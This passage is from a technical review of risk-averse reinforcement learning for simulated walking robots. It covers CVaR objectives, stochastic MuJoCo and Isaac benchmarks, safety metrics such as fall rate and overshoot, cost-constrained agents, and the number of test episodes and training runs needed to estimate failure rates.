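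$$h(z)=q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\min(z-q,\,0)$$

with q as the α-quantile of the starting distribution. Every later decision then refers to the same standard, set at the start.

Moghimi and Ku prove, under idealised conditions, that each round leaves the objective at least as high as before and that its value converges. This does not guarantee the best policy. Under pure CVaR, the agent that always takes the sure 0.01 would keep doing so. A mixed measure with 5% of its weight on the plain average is enough to make the gamble look better, because returns above the threshold now count too.

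In a simulated trading task with α = 0.2, the static method and a version of DSAC that applies CVaR at each step reached similar CVaR, but the static method had a higher average return. In this task, correcting the inconsistency reduced the agent's unnecessary caution without improving its worst episodes.

For a walking robot, consistency over the episode is not always an improvement. Once an agent that maximises static CVaR has collected enough reward to stay above its threshold whatever happens next, a fall no longer affects its score, so in Walker2D it could fall near the end of a good episode. An agent that applies CVaR in every state still has a reason to stay upright, because a fall always lowers the return from that point on. If the engineer is worried about broken hardware, the per-state rule may be better, even though it maximises neither form of CVaR. The alternative is to keep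 the static measure and add an explicit penalty for falling to the reward.

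## Which simulated walking tasks are used, and where does their risk come from?

Risk-averse training can only make a difference in a task where bad outcomes happen partly by chance. In simulated walking, chance can come from the starting pose, the robot's body, the ground or the reward. The table describes the common tasks in their standard form, before researchers add any other sources of risk.

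| Task | What the agent controls | What ends an episode early | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, three torques | Torso too low, or tilted by more than 0.2 radians | Starting pose |
| Walker2D | Two legs, six torques | Torso too low or too high, or tilted by more than 1 radian | Starting pose |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner, six torques | Nothing | Starting pose |
| Ant | Four legs, eight torques | Torso too low or too high | Starting pose |
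| BipedalWalkerHardcore | Two legs, four joints | A fall, which also costs 100 points | The obstacle course |
| ANYmal on rough terrain | Four legs, twelve joints | The torso touching something | Terrain, friction, pushes, sensor noise |

### Why MuJoCo's walkers needed extra risk

The first four bodies come with MuJoCo, a program that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. Hopper is the easiest to fail because its tilt limit is only about 11 degrees. HalfCheetah has no formal failure condition, so it can land on its back and keep collecting reward until the time limit. PyBullet, a free alternative to MuJoCo, has its own Ant and Hopper. Both tasks reward forward progress and deduct for effort and collisions, and Schubert and colleagues treat a fall as an explicit failure.

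MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the same state and torques always produce the same next state. The only built-in randomness is in the starting state. Gymnasium places Hopper upright at a height of 1.25 and shifts each position and velocity by a random amount of up to 0.005. Foot contact with the ground can magnify these small differences, so a mediocre policy may finish some runs and fall in others.

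This leaves little variation in returns for a distributional critic to learn. If the policy is deterministic too, each state leads to a single return, so a perfect critic would predict that return at every quantile, and CVaR would equal the mean at every α. A policy that varies its actions adds some randomness, but the agent can remove it by choosing the same action each time it is in the same state.

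### The stochastic MuJoCo protocol

Urpí and colleagues (2021) therefore added randomness to the reward in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They studied offline learning, in which an agent trains only on recorded runs. Their data came from D4RL, a public collection of runs by agents of varying skill. The "expert" data come from a fully trained agent and the "medium" data from one with about half the expert's return.

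The new reward at each step is

$$R_t=\bar r_t-p\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the robot is in the penalty zone}]\cdot B$$

where r̄ₜ is the original reward, p is the penalty and B is a random number that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Penalty zone | Penalty | Average cost per step in the zone | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 4 (medium data) or 10 (expert data) | 70 | 7 | 200 steps |
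| Walker2D | Tilt beyond 0.5 radians | 30 | 3 | 500 steps |
| Hopper | Tilt beyond 0.1 radians | 50 | 5 | 500 steps |

For Walker2D and Hopper, the zone is the outer half of the tilt that the standard task allows. A robot that leans beyond the allowed tilt falls, which ends both the episode and the penalties. The change therefore adds a random penalty for leaning but leaves the fall as deterministic as before.

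Later papers have reused the protocol, and Moghimi and Ku extended it from recorded data to agents that learn by acting, but its details have changed between papers. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) kept the 10% chance of a penalty and used the speed limit of 4 for data that a half-trained cheetah generated while it was learning. For the same kind of data, *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) set the limit at 5 and the chance at 5%. This halves the average penalty for speeding, so HalfCheetah scores from the two papers aren't comparable, even though both describe the benchmark as stochastic D4RL.

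### Do the added penalties behave like catastrophes?

Urpí and colleagues meant the cheetah's penalty to represent the "rare but catastrophic event of the robot breaking". But a cheetah that exceeds the speed limit for all 200 steps of a run would incur the penalty 20 times on average, and it keeps running after each one.

Even with the lower 5% chance, the number of penalties in 200 steps of speeding has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3:

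$$200\times0.05=10,\qquad \sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}\approx3.1$$

Speeding loses an average of 700 points per episode, and some loss is almost certain, since the chance of avoiding every penalty is about 1 in 28,500. If speeding instead carried a 5% chance per episode of a single accident with a 14,000-point penalty, the average loss would be the same, but 95% of episodes would have no penalty on average.

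| | Penalties of 70, 5% chance per step | One accident of 14,000, 5% chance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 700 | 700 |
| Standard deviation | About 216 | About 3,050 |
| Episodes with no loss | 0.004% | 95% |
| Average loss in the worst tenth of episodes | About 1,100 | 7,000 |

The difference determines how much the task can reveal about an agent's attitude to risk. HalfCheetah earns roughly 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, so running x metres per second over the limit for 200 steps earns 200x extra points. Speeding raises the plain average return only if x is above 3.5, and raises CVaR at α = 0.1 only if x is above about 5.5. A risk-agnostic agent and a risk-averse one should therefore behave differently only between those two values. With the single accident, that range would be 3.5 to 35.

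The number of penalties is even more predictable in longer episodes. Fukazawa and colleagues also tested their agents for 1,000 steps. An agent that sped constantly would incur about 50 penalties on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so the standard deviation falls from 31% of the mean to 14%.

The penalties are also too frequent to test whether an agent can learn from rare events. A speeding cheetah is penalized about once every 20 steps, so its critic soon has thousands of examples. By comparison, a robot with a 5% chance of falling at some point in 200 steps has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of falling at each step. The cheetah task would never expose the earlier problem, where the critic had too few quantiles to represent gait B's falls.

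Some published results fit this criticism. On the expert cheetah data, Urpí and colleagues found that their risk-agnostic agent also slowed down, because the average reward for speeding was low. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani were surprised by how well their risk-agnostic agent did on CVaR, and suggested that the average and the CVaR are "highly correlated" on these datasets. Fukazawa and colleagues describe the cheetah's penalty as "light and non-terminating", which they say makes running near the threshold worthwhile.

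The medium cheetah data are an exception. The risk-averse and risk-agnostic agents had similar average returns on them, but the risk-averse agent's worst tenth of returns was much better. An offline agent has to stay close to the gaits in its recordings, and slower running apparently did not raise the average. The protocol can therefore detect a preference for steadier returns, which is a real effect of risk-averse training, but that preference is weak evidence that an agent would avoid a rare disaster.

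The criticism also applies less to the two tilt tasks, where a robot may enter the penalty zone only briefly. A hopper that leans too far for two steps in an episode has a 19% chance of being penalised. The penalty is therefore uncertain, but at 50 points it is small compared with a typical return of 1,000 or more.

Random penalties can make a good test if the risky option scores higher on average. In Urpí and colleagues' simplest example, a car loses 10 points per time step until it reaches a goal, and each step above a speed limit carries a 20% chance of losing another 25. Driving at full speed shortens the trip from 33 steps to 24, which saves 90 points, while the penalties for the 13 steps above the limit total 65 on average. A risk-agnostic agent should therefore exceed the limit. Theirs did, and it scored 80 on average but only 16 in its worst tenth of episodes. The risk-averse agent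 stayed below the limit and scored 48 on both measures.

### Risky regions and speed limits

Other researchers make a particular area risky. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani built a task in which an ant must reach a goal at (10, 10) and a circle of radius 3 around (5, 5) is dangerous. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, plus a small bonus for speed. Their appendix gives two versions of the danger: a 10% chance per step of losing 50 points, and a 5% chance of losing 90. The average loss is nearly the same in both.

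Even a risk-agnostic agent has a reason to avoid the circle in this task. For an ant that starts at (0, 0), going around it lengthens the path from 14.1 to 15.4. At a steady walking speed, the extra distance lowers the return by only about half as much as the average penalty for walking straight through, so an agent that takes the straight path doesn't maximise even its average return.

A different design avoids this problem by adding noise with an average of zero. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, used it for HalfCheetah, for a simulated swimmer and for a pole balanced on a cart. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, adapted it for three bodies:

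| Body | Risky region | Standard deviation of the added reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Position above 0.5 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 10 |
| Ant | Position above 0.5 | 7 |

Granados and Pacheco also changed the reward so that running in either direction earns points, and added the robot's position to its observations. The noise does not lower the average reward, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to avoid the region. They can then measure caution directly by the share of steps the agent spends there.

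This is a cleaner test of whether an agent responds to risk, but it is a poor model of a fall. The noise raises the reward as often as it lowers it, and it largely cancels out over a run. After 1,000 steps in the cheetah's noisy region, the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 316 points, while returns often reach several thousand. A cautious robot also loses little reward, because it can run the other way, whereas a walking robot that slows down before a staircase makes slower progress on its task.

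Noise can also interfere with learning. Luo and colleagues chose their three bodies partly because risk-neutral training failed when they added similar noise to other MuJoCo tasks. A gap between two agents in a noisy task may therefore reflect how well each algorithm learns from noisy data as well as how strongly it avoids risk.

Safety-Gymnasium, a library of tasks for agents that must obey constraints, puts speed limits on the MuJoCo bodies. Each step above the limit adds 1 to a cost that the library records separately from the reward, and the agent must keep its total cost within a budget. Exceeding the limit always adds the same cost, so these tasks test whether an agent obeys a rule, which it can learn to do without a return distribution.

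### Obstacle courses and rough ground

In BipedalWalkerHardcore, the risk comes from the course, which has a new sequence of obstacles in each episode. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page lists these obstacles as ladders, stumps and pitfalls. The agent controls the hips and knees of a two-dimensional, two-legged robot. It observes 24 numbers, including the robot's joint angles and speeds, whether each foot is touching the ground, and ten distance readings from a simulated laser scanner. The scanner's range is limited, so two courses may look identical until the robot is committed to a step.

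OpenAI's *BipedalWalker v2* lists a reward of a little over 300 points for reaching the far end, a small deduction for using the motors, and a penalty of 100 for falling. A fall also ends the episode, according to the description in DI-engine, another software library. Compared with a complete run, a fall lowers the total by about 100 points at the end of the course and about 400 at the start. It can happen only once per episode, so the loss doesn't average out over the steps as the cheetah's penalties do. That makes it a better model of an accident, although the designers still had to choose the size of the penalty.

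The tasks closest to real robots run in Isaac Gym and its successor Isaac Lab, NVIDIA simulators that can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. Ovinnikov and colleagues train 8,192 copies of ANYmal at once on stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles. Friction, joint positions, motor behaviour and outside pushes can vary at random. In tests, the robot acts 50 times a second and receives one of five commands: stand still, walk forwards at 0.5 or 1 metre per second, walk diagonally, or walk while turning. The training reward already penalises failures and collisions, so even a risk-agnostic agent is trained to avoid them to some extent.

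Nobody has to invent a random penalty here, because an unlucky combination of ground, push and sensor error can bring the robot down. But the experimenter still decides how common the bad luck is. Ovinnikov and colleagues set the share of test robots on terrain level ℓ with the rule

$$p_v(\ell)\propto(\ell+1)^{v-1}$$

With ten levels numbered from 0, for example, the hardest level gets 10% of robots when v = 1, 18% when v = 2 and 26% when v = 3. Each test is also run with the usual sensor noise and with double that amount. A failure rate from such a task is measured under one particular mixture of conditions, and a robot that works mostly on flat floors would face a different mixture.

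The time limit also affects the measured failure rate. Each test lasts 60 seconds, an episode counts as a success after 40 seconds, and the researchers discard any episode still running at the end. A robot that survives its first episode has 20 seconds left, so its second episode counts only if it fails. If the robots had a steady 5% chance of failing in any 40 seconds, the recorded rate would be about 7%. This bias affects every method, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the ranking.

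## What should be measured when a single failure is costly?

A test of a walking policy records rewards, joint angles, contacts and falls at every step, and the experimenter has to reduce these to a few numbers. The table lists the usual metrics, but an unsafe or useless robot can score well on any one of them.

| Metric | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Mean total reward per episode | How often the robot falls |
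| CVaR of return | Mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes | Falls that cost little reward |
| Failure rate | Share of episodes that end in a defined failure | Refusals, and how bad each failure was |
| Early terminations | Share of episodes that a stopping rule ends before the time limit | Whether the event would damage a robot |
| Time until a fall | Average time upright, up to the time limit | How many robots fall |
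| Time beyond a safety limit | Share of steps with too much speed or tilt | How far beyond the limit the robot goes |
| Overshoot | Average distance beyond the limit | How often the robot exceeds it |
| Harmful contacts | Number of knocks to the body or legs | The force of each knock |
| Tracking error | Gap between commanded and actual velocity | Robots that fell, if the average excludes them |
| Failures during training | Falls or violations before training ends | How safe the finished policy is |

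### Equal returns, different numbers of falls

Suppose two walkers earn 4 points per step for up to 1,000 steps. One falls in 5% of its episodes, always at step 200, and the other falls in 40%, always at step 900.

| | Rare early falls | Frequent late falls |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a fall | 5% | 40% |
| Average return | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Average time upright | 960 steps | 960 steps |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

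The average returns are equal because an early fall loses 3,200 points and a late one loses only 400. The walker that falls eight times as often even scores better on CVaR, because CVaR also measures lost reward rather than damage.

The failure rate distinguishes these two walkers, but it depends on the length of the test. A robot with a steady 1% chance of falling each second would fail in 2% of two-second episodes, 10% of ten-second episodes and 55% of 80-second episodes. Published tests vary this much in length. Zeng and Dixit reset their simulated robots every 100 steps, which is two seconds at their real robot's control rate, and required the real robot to stay up for 80 seconds on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. Falls per hour of walking would be easier to compare across tests.

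Their grass trials, 15 for each policy, show how easily the metrics disagree:

| Policy | Success rate | Average time before failure | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR floor, α = 0.05 | 85% | 77.0 s | 1.01 |
| CVaR floor, α = 0.25 | 60% | 59.2 s | 1.14 |
| PPO (risk-agnostic) | 55% | 64.2 s | 1.09 |

The policies rank differently in each column, although chance could explain the smaller gaps. When Zeng and Dixit used an algorithm to choose among the three by reward, it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that succeeded most often. They list this as a limitation of their method.

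### Upright but not walking

Failure rate should be measured alongside task performance, because a robot can reach a failure rate of zero by standing still. Schneider and colleagues unintentionally trained a policy that did this. It was a comparison policy whose most cautious setting gave no reward for following the commanded velocity, so it learned to stop walking. Counting only early terminations would have made it look safe, so they also reported the velocity error.

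*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) reports survival and success separately for a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. A run counts as a success if the robot's average forward speed is within 15% of the commanded speed. At a commanded speed of 2.1 metres per second, a policy trained with a hand-designed reward survived all 20 runs but succeeded in none.

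Measuring success by average speed can also miss poor movement. Two other policies scored 100% on both measures at 0.3 metres per second, but videos showed the robot moving its legs far too fast and bouncing up and down. *Robot Motion Transition with a Human Motion Prior* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which errors in body position and orientation must stay below set limits throughout the run.

Some papers combine falls and failures to finish in one number. In *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), an episode fails if the robot sinks too low, tilts by more than 30 degrees or takes longer than 20 seconds to finish. This puts a slow robot that may only need more time in the same category as a fallen one that may need a new leg. In Zeng and Dixit's trials on a ramp, the most cautious policy failed in 45% of trials, but that figure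 includes the 30% of all trials in which the robot didn't climb.

Average tracking error also depends on which robots are included. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) calculates all its metrics, except the success rate, only for robots that finish the course. Suppose half the robots walk on easy ground with an error of 0.1 metres per second, and half walk on hard ground with an error of 0.3. The average error is 0.2 if all of them finish, but it improves to 0.1 if every robot on hard ground falls and is excluded.

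*Robot Motion Transition with a Human Motion Prior* includes failed episodes up to the moment they end. This helps less than one might expect, because a robot that falls early contributes few time steps. If the robots on hard ground fall a tenth of the way through and every time step counts equally, the average error is still only 0.12. Energy use can also make a failing policy look good. One of Atasever and colleagues' policies failed every run at 1.6 metres per second, yet it used less energy for the distance covered than the hand-designed policy, which survived every run.

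### How often, how far and how hard

Suppose a walker should not tilt by more than 0.2 radians. Over 1,000 steps, one policy exceeds the limit by 0.05 radians for 200 steps, and another exceeds it by 0.5 radians for 20 steps. Adding up the excess over all steps gives 10 for both, so the total cannot be used to tell a slight lean from a near-fall.

Counting contacts poses the same problem, because a brush against a step counts as much as a hard collision. Schneider and colleagues improve on this by making their collision penalty depend on the force of impact. But if a penalty is proportional to force, a hundred 5-newton knocks add up to the same penalty as one 500-newton knock. The highest force in each episode is a better indicator of breakage.

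### The extreme-value study

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, report both time beyond a limit and overshoot. They wanted to improve a distributional critic's estimates of rare, very bad outcomes. With N samples, the variance of an estimated quantile θ at level τ is approximately

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N f(\theta)^2}$$

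where f(θ) is the probability density at that quantile. Rare outcomes have a low density, so the estimate is unreliable exactly where a risk-averse agent needs it.

Their agent, EVAC, replaces the far tail with a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. If X is a loss (the return with its sign reversed) and u is a high threshold, then for many distributions

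$$P(X-u\le x\mid X>u)\approx 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ sets how slowly their probability falls as they get larger. EVAC puts the threshold at the 96% quantile and uses the fitted curve for the worst 4%. It fits the curve to samples from its own critic, so the curve smooths the critic's predictions but adds no new data about accidents. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, later used a related method to protect investments against market shocks. Their method reduced losses in extreme scenarios, but they did not test it on robots.

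The walking tests used a version of the stochastic MuJoCo protocol in which each step beyond the limit on speed or tilt carried a 5% chance of a 30- or 50-point penalty. Here, "percentage failure" means the share of steps beyond the limit, not the share of episodes that end in a fall. The table compares EVAC with DSAC, using averages over five trained agents.

| Body | Agent | Steps beyond limit | Mean overshoot | Average return |
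|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | EVAC | 2.9% | 0.11 | 1,502 |
| HalfCheetah | DSAC | 27.4% | 0.33 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | EVAC | 3.7% | 0.04 | 257 |
| Hopper | DSAC | 50.5% | 0.05 | 374 |
| Walker2D | EVAC | 3.0% | 0.41 | 173 |
| Walker2D | DSAC | 20.2% | 0.17 | 588 |

On HalfCheetah, EVAC kept to the speed limit far better with almost no loss of return. On Walker2D, it exceeded the tilt limit least often but had the largest overshoot of the four algorithms studied. If the overshoot covers only steps beyond the 0.2-radian limit, the EVAC walker leaned by about 35 degrees on average during those steps, compared with 21 for DSAC. The study's definition is ambiguous, however, because its formula averages the absolute difference between the tilt and the limit, which would give a perfectly upright walker an overshoot of 0.2.

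A more basic problem is that the two walkers had average returns of 173 and 588, well below the roughly 1,000 that standing still earns. The EVAC walkers probably fell within about the first 200 steps, even though their "percentage failure" was only 3%.

A policy can also have a good CVaR while often exceeding the limit, if the penalty for each violation is small. Lowering EVAC's threshold to the 90% quantile raised the cheetah's CVaR from 157 to 184 but increased its time over the speed limit from 3% to 35%. In another test, where penalties averaged only about a point per step of speeding, DSAC's cheetah had a higher CVaR than EVAC's (210 versus 116) but was over the limit 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for EVAC's.

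These CVaR figures appear to come from the agents' own critics, because the study calculates them with the formula that the agents optimise. This is risky because the critics' predictions can be inaccurate. For DSAC's hopper, predicted returns differed from recorded ones by 87 points on average, nearly as much as its reported CVaR of 91. An evaluation should calculate CVaR from recorded episodes.

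### What does a fall cost?

With separate figures for return and falls, one can work out how expensive a fall must be for caution to pay. If policies A and B have average returns R_A and R_B and fall rates p_A and p_B, they are equally good when each fall costs

$$c^*=\frac{R_A-R_B}{p_A-p_B}$$

on top of the reward it forfeits. In the two-gait example, this is 5.45 / 0.045, or about 121 points.

Suppose 100 points represent a delivery worth €10. The cautious gait B then becomes the better choice once a fall causes about €12 of damage, which almost any repair would exceed. But once a fall costs more than 89.55 / 0.005 = 17,910 points, or about €1,790, refusing the delivery is better than using gait B, because a robot that stays at home earns nothing but never falls.

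An engineer cannot determine how bad a failure is by examining only the robot. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a self-driving car's reward should reflect the interests of many people, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents. The weights given to these interests may differ between regions and even for the same car in different settings. Similarly, if a walking robot falls, its owner pays for repairs, but someone standing below it on a staircase could be injured. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward matches such interests.

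One proposal is to express rewards in money and check how much risk a reward function implies is acceptable. The check is to find the odds at which a risky option and a safe one have the same expected reward, then ask whether people would accept that risk. In BipedalWalkerHardcore, for example, finishing the course earns about 300 points and falling loses 100. A robot that finishes a quarter of its attempts and falls at the very start of the rest averages about zero, the same as one that never sets off. The reward function therefore implies that three falls per finished course are acceptable.

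The weight given to a failure when judging policies need not equal the penalty used to train them. In *ROSARL* (2023), an agent crossing a grid with lava needed a larger penalty as its movements became more random. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, the balance between reward and safety was highly sensitive to the size of the penalty, and a fixed penalty could not ensure that an agent met a given safety budget. A penalty that produces good behaviour in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to how serious a failure is.

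Plotting falls against task success or average return allows policies to be compared without setting a price for a fall. The two gaits and the robot that stays at home are three points on such a plot, and the slopes between them are the prices 121 and 17,910. Readers who know what a fall would cost them can pick the best policy for their case. A policy with more falls and a lower return than another is worse at every positive price.

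The plot also shows options that a single penalty per fall would miss. Suppose gait C falls in 2% of episodes and averages 90 points. Someone who allows falls in at most 2% of episodes would choose C over B, but no penalty per fall makes C the best of the three gaits. Using A in a third of episodes and B in the rest would also give a 2% fall rate, with a higher average of 91.4 points.

### Limits on average cost and on the worst cases

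Instead of pricing failures, an engineer can give the agent a separate safety cost C and a limit d. The usual rule limits the expected cost, E[C] ≤ d. A stricter rule limits the average over the most expensive fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[C\mid C\ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right]\le d$$

where the inverse of F_C gives the cost at each quantile.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the expected-cost rule and the tail rule with a two-step episode in which each step costs 1 if the agent moves. The limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8 and satisfies the expected-cost rule, but 81% of its episodes cost 2 and exceed the limit. Under the tail rule with α = 0.1, at most 9.5% of episodes could cost 2.

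WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) applies the tail rule. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that drives to a goal past a hazardous area. Each step in the hazard added a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15.

| Agent | Average cost | Cost in worst tenth of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on worst half (α = 0.5) | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
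| Limit on worst tenth (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost met that limit, but its worst tenth of episodes cost more than twice as much as the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. The constrained agent's worst tenth accounted for about 99% of its total cost. Few of its episodes cost close to the average of 14.3; most cost little or nothing, and a few cost over 100. With only three training runs, each tested 100 times, a single bad training run could have produced all the high-cost episodes.

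WCSAC's critic assumes that costs follow a bell curve, and at α = 0.1 it estimates CVaR as the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. If a tenth of runs have a cost of 142 and the rest have a cost of zero, the estimate is 89, while the true CVaR is 142. Later versions of WCSAC learn quantiles instead.

When the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the fall rate. If the fall rate p is below α, the CVaR is p/α, so keeping it below 0.5 at α = 0.1 means keeping the fall rate below 5%. A CVaR limit differs from a fall-rate limit only when failures vary in severity, for example in impact force or time spent in danger.

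An agent can meet a cost limit without completing its task. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained WCSAC in a version of the guarded maze. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent could get stuck and take neither the short path nor the safe one. They suggest that it explored too little because it overestimated the cost of the safe path.

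### Falls during training

Failures during training matter if a real robot is learning, because each fall can break it. They matter much less when thousands of simulated robots learn in parallel. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) plots return against the total number of safety violations so far, which shows how many violations each level of performance required. A larger penalty for failure led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

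Another common metric is the cost rate, the total safety cost in training divided by the number of steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that this doesn't distinguish rare severe violations from frequent mild ones. It proposes dividing the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode length, taking the highest value in each batch and averaging over batches. In a 50-step episode, eight unsafe steps in a row score 0.16, while eight whose longest run is three score 0.06. This metric reflects how long a violation lasts but not how violent it is, so a crash that lasts one step gets almost the lowest possible score.

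### The smallest useful set

Four measurements of the finished policy would expose the weaknesses above. If the policy is trained on a real robot, falls during training must also be counted.

| Report | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Shares of all episodes that end in success, a fall, a refusal or another failure, with speed and posture limits that apply throughout a successful run | Equal returns with different fall rates; robots that stand still; falls mixed with slow runs; tracking scores that leave out fallen robots; poor gaits with the right average speed |
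| Falls per hour of walking | Failure rates that look low because the test was short |
| Average return over all episodes, without penalties for failure | How much performance caution costs, so that readers can apply their own price for a fall |
| Highest impact force and largest overshoot in each episode, averaged over the worst tenth of episodes for each | Rare severe events hidden by averages, totals, contact counts or time beyond a limit |

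## How many trials does it take to establish a failure rate?

A robot that completes 50 test episodes without a fall may still fall in one episode out of 20 in the long run. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, it completes n episodes without a fall with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 50, this probability drops to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out failure rates above 1% takes about 300 episodes without a fall.

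### What ordinary testing can show

When some episodes do end in a fall, a *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. With k falls in n episodes and p̂ = k/n, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automating robot training, lists the intervals for ten independent trials. A count of 0 out of 10 fits any true rate up to 28%, and 5 out of 10 fits anything from 24% to 76%. Tests this small are common. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, put the usual number of trials for robot arms at 10 to 60.

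For rare falls, precision depends almost entirely on how many falls the test records. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of episodes needed for a relative error of ε as

$$n>\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1% with a 10% relative error takes 9,900 episodes, which would contain about 99 falls. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same relative error takes 100 billion episodes.

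Comparing two policies is harder than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. Experimenters usually fix two error rates in advance. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the *power* is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, each policy needs about

$$n\approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

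episodes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 trials per policy for telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Telling failure rates of 4.8% and 6.2% apart, as in one published comparison of walking policies, takes about 4,200 episodes per policy, or 4,300 with a standard correction for whole-number counts. With 1,000 episodes each, the test would detect this difference only 28% of the time.

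| Failure rate | Clean episodes needed to rule out this rate or a higher one | Episodes per policy needed to detect a halving of this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 435 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,000 |

Real robots rarely get this much testing. Zeng and Dixit tested each policy 15 times on grass. The most cautious policy succeeded in 85% of trials and the risk-agnostic one in 55%, or roughly 13 and 8 successes. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, so even the widest gap in those trials could be due to chance.

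CVaR uses less of the data than a failure rate does. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of 50 episodes is the average of the worst two and a half, with the third-worst episode given half weight. Gait A, which earns 100 points but falls in 5% of episodes and then earns 0, has a true CVaR of 0 at this level. A 50-episode test could give 100, 60, 20 or 0, depending on whether the gait falls zero, one, two, or at least three times.

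| Falls in 50 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100 |
| One | 20% | 60 |
| Two | 26% | 20 |
| Three or more | 46% | 0 |

The estimate is too high more than half the time and never too low. Resampling the recorded episodes is a common way to put an interval around a CVaR, but it wouldn't help when all 50 episodes are clean, because no resample would contain a fall.

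### Why more episodes cannot replace more training runs

All these calculations assume that episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions the claim covers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the experimenter tested, regardless of the number of trials with each. Similarly, 1,000 episodes on ten terrain layouts show little about how a robot would perform on an eleventh.

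Two training runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed can produce policies with very different failure rates. Testing one policy for a million episodes measures its failure rate almost perfectly, but shows hardly anything about the failure rates of other policies the algorithm might produce. A company can therefore evaluate a policy it wants to ship by running many episodes, but a researcher who claims that one training method is safer than another needs to train policies with each method several times, using different seeds.

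With m training runs and n test episodes for each, the variance of the method's estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episodes}}^2}{mn}$$

The first term comes from differences between the trained policies, and the second from chance in the test episodes. Running more episodes reduces only the second term. Suppose a method's policies fail in 5% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between training runs.

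| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.74 |

Running ten times as many episodes barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 5,000 over 20 training runs nearly halves the error. If two methods had average failure rates of 4.8% and 6.2%, and each varied this much between training runs, telling them apart would take about 72 runs of each, even with unlimited test episodes. The spread of 3 points is an assumption, and researchers can only find the real figure for their method by training it several times.

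The best-known advice on this problem comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). As *Physical AI* summarises it, the paper warns against reporting a single average from a few runs. It recommends confidence intervals, performance profiles and robust averages such as the interquartile mean, and provides a software library, rliable, that calculates them.

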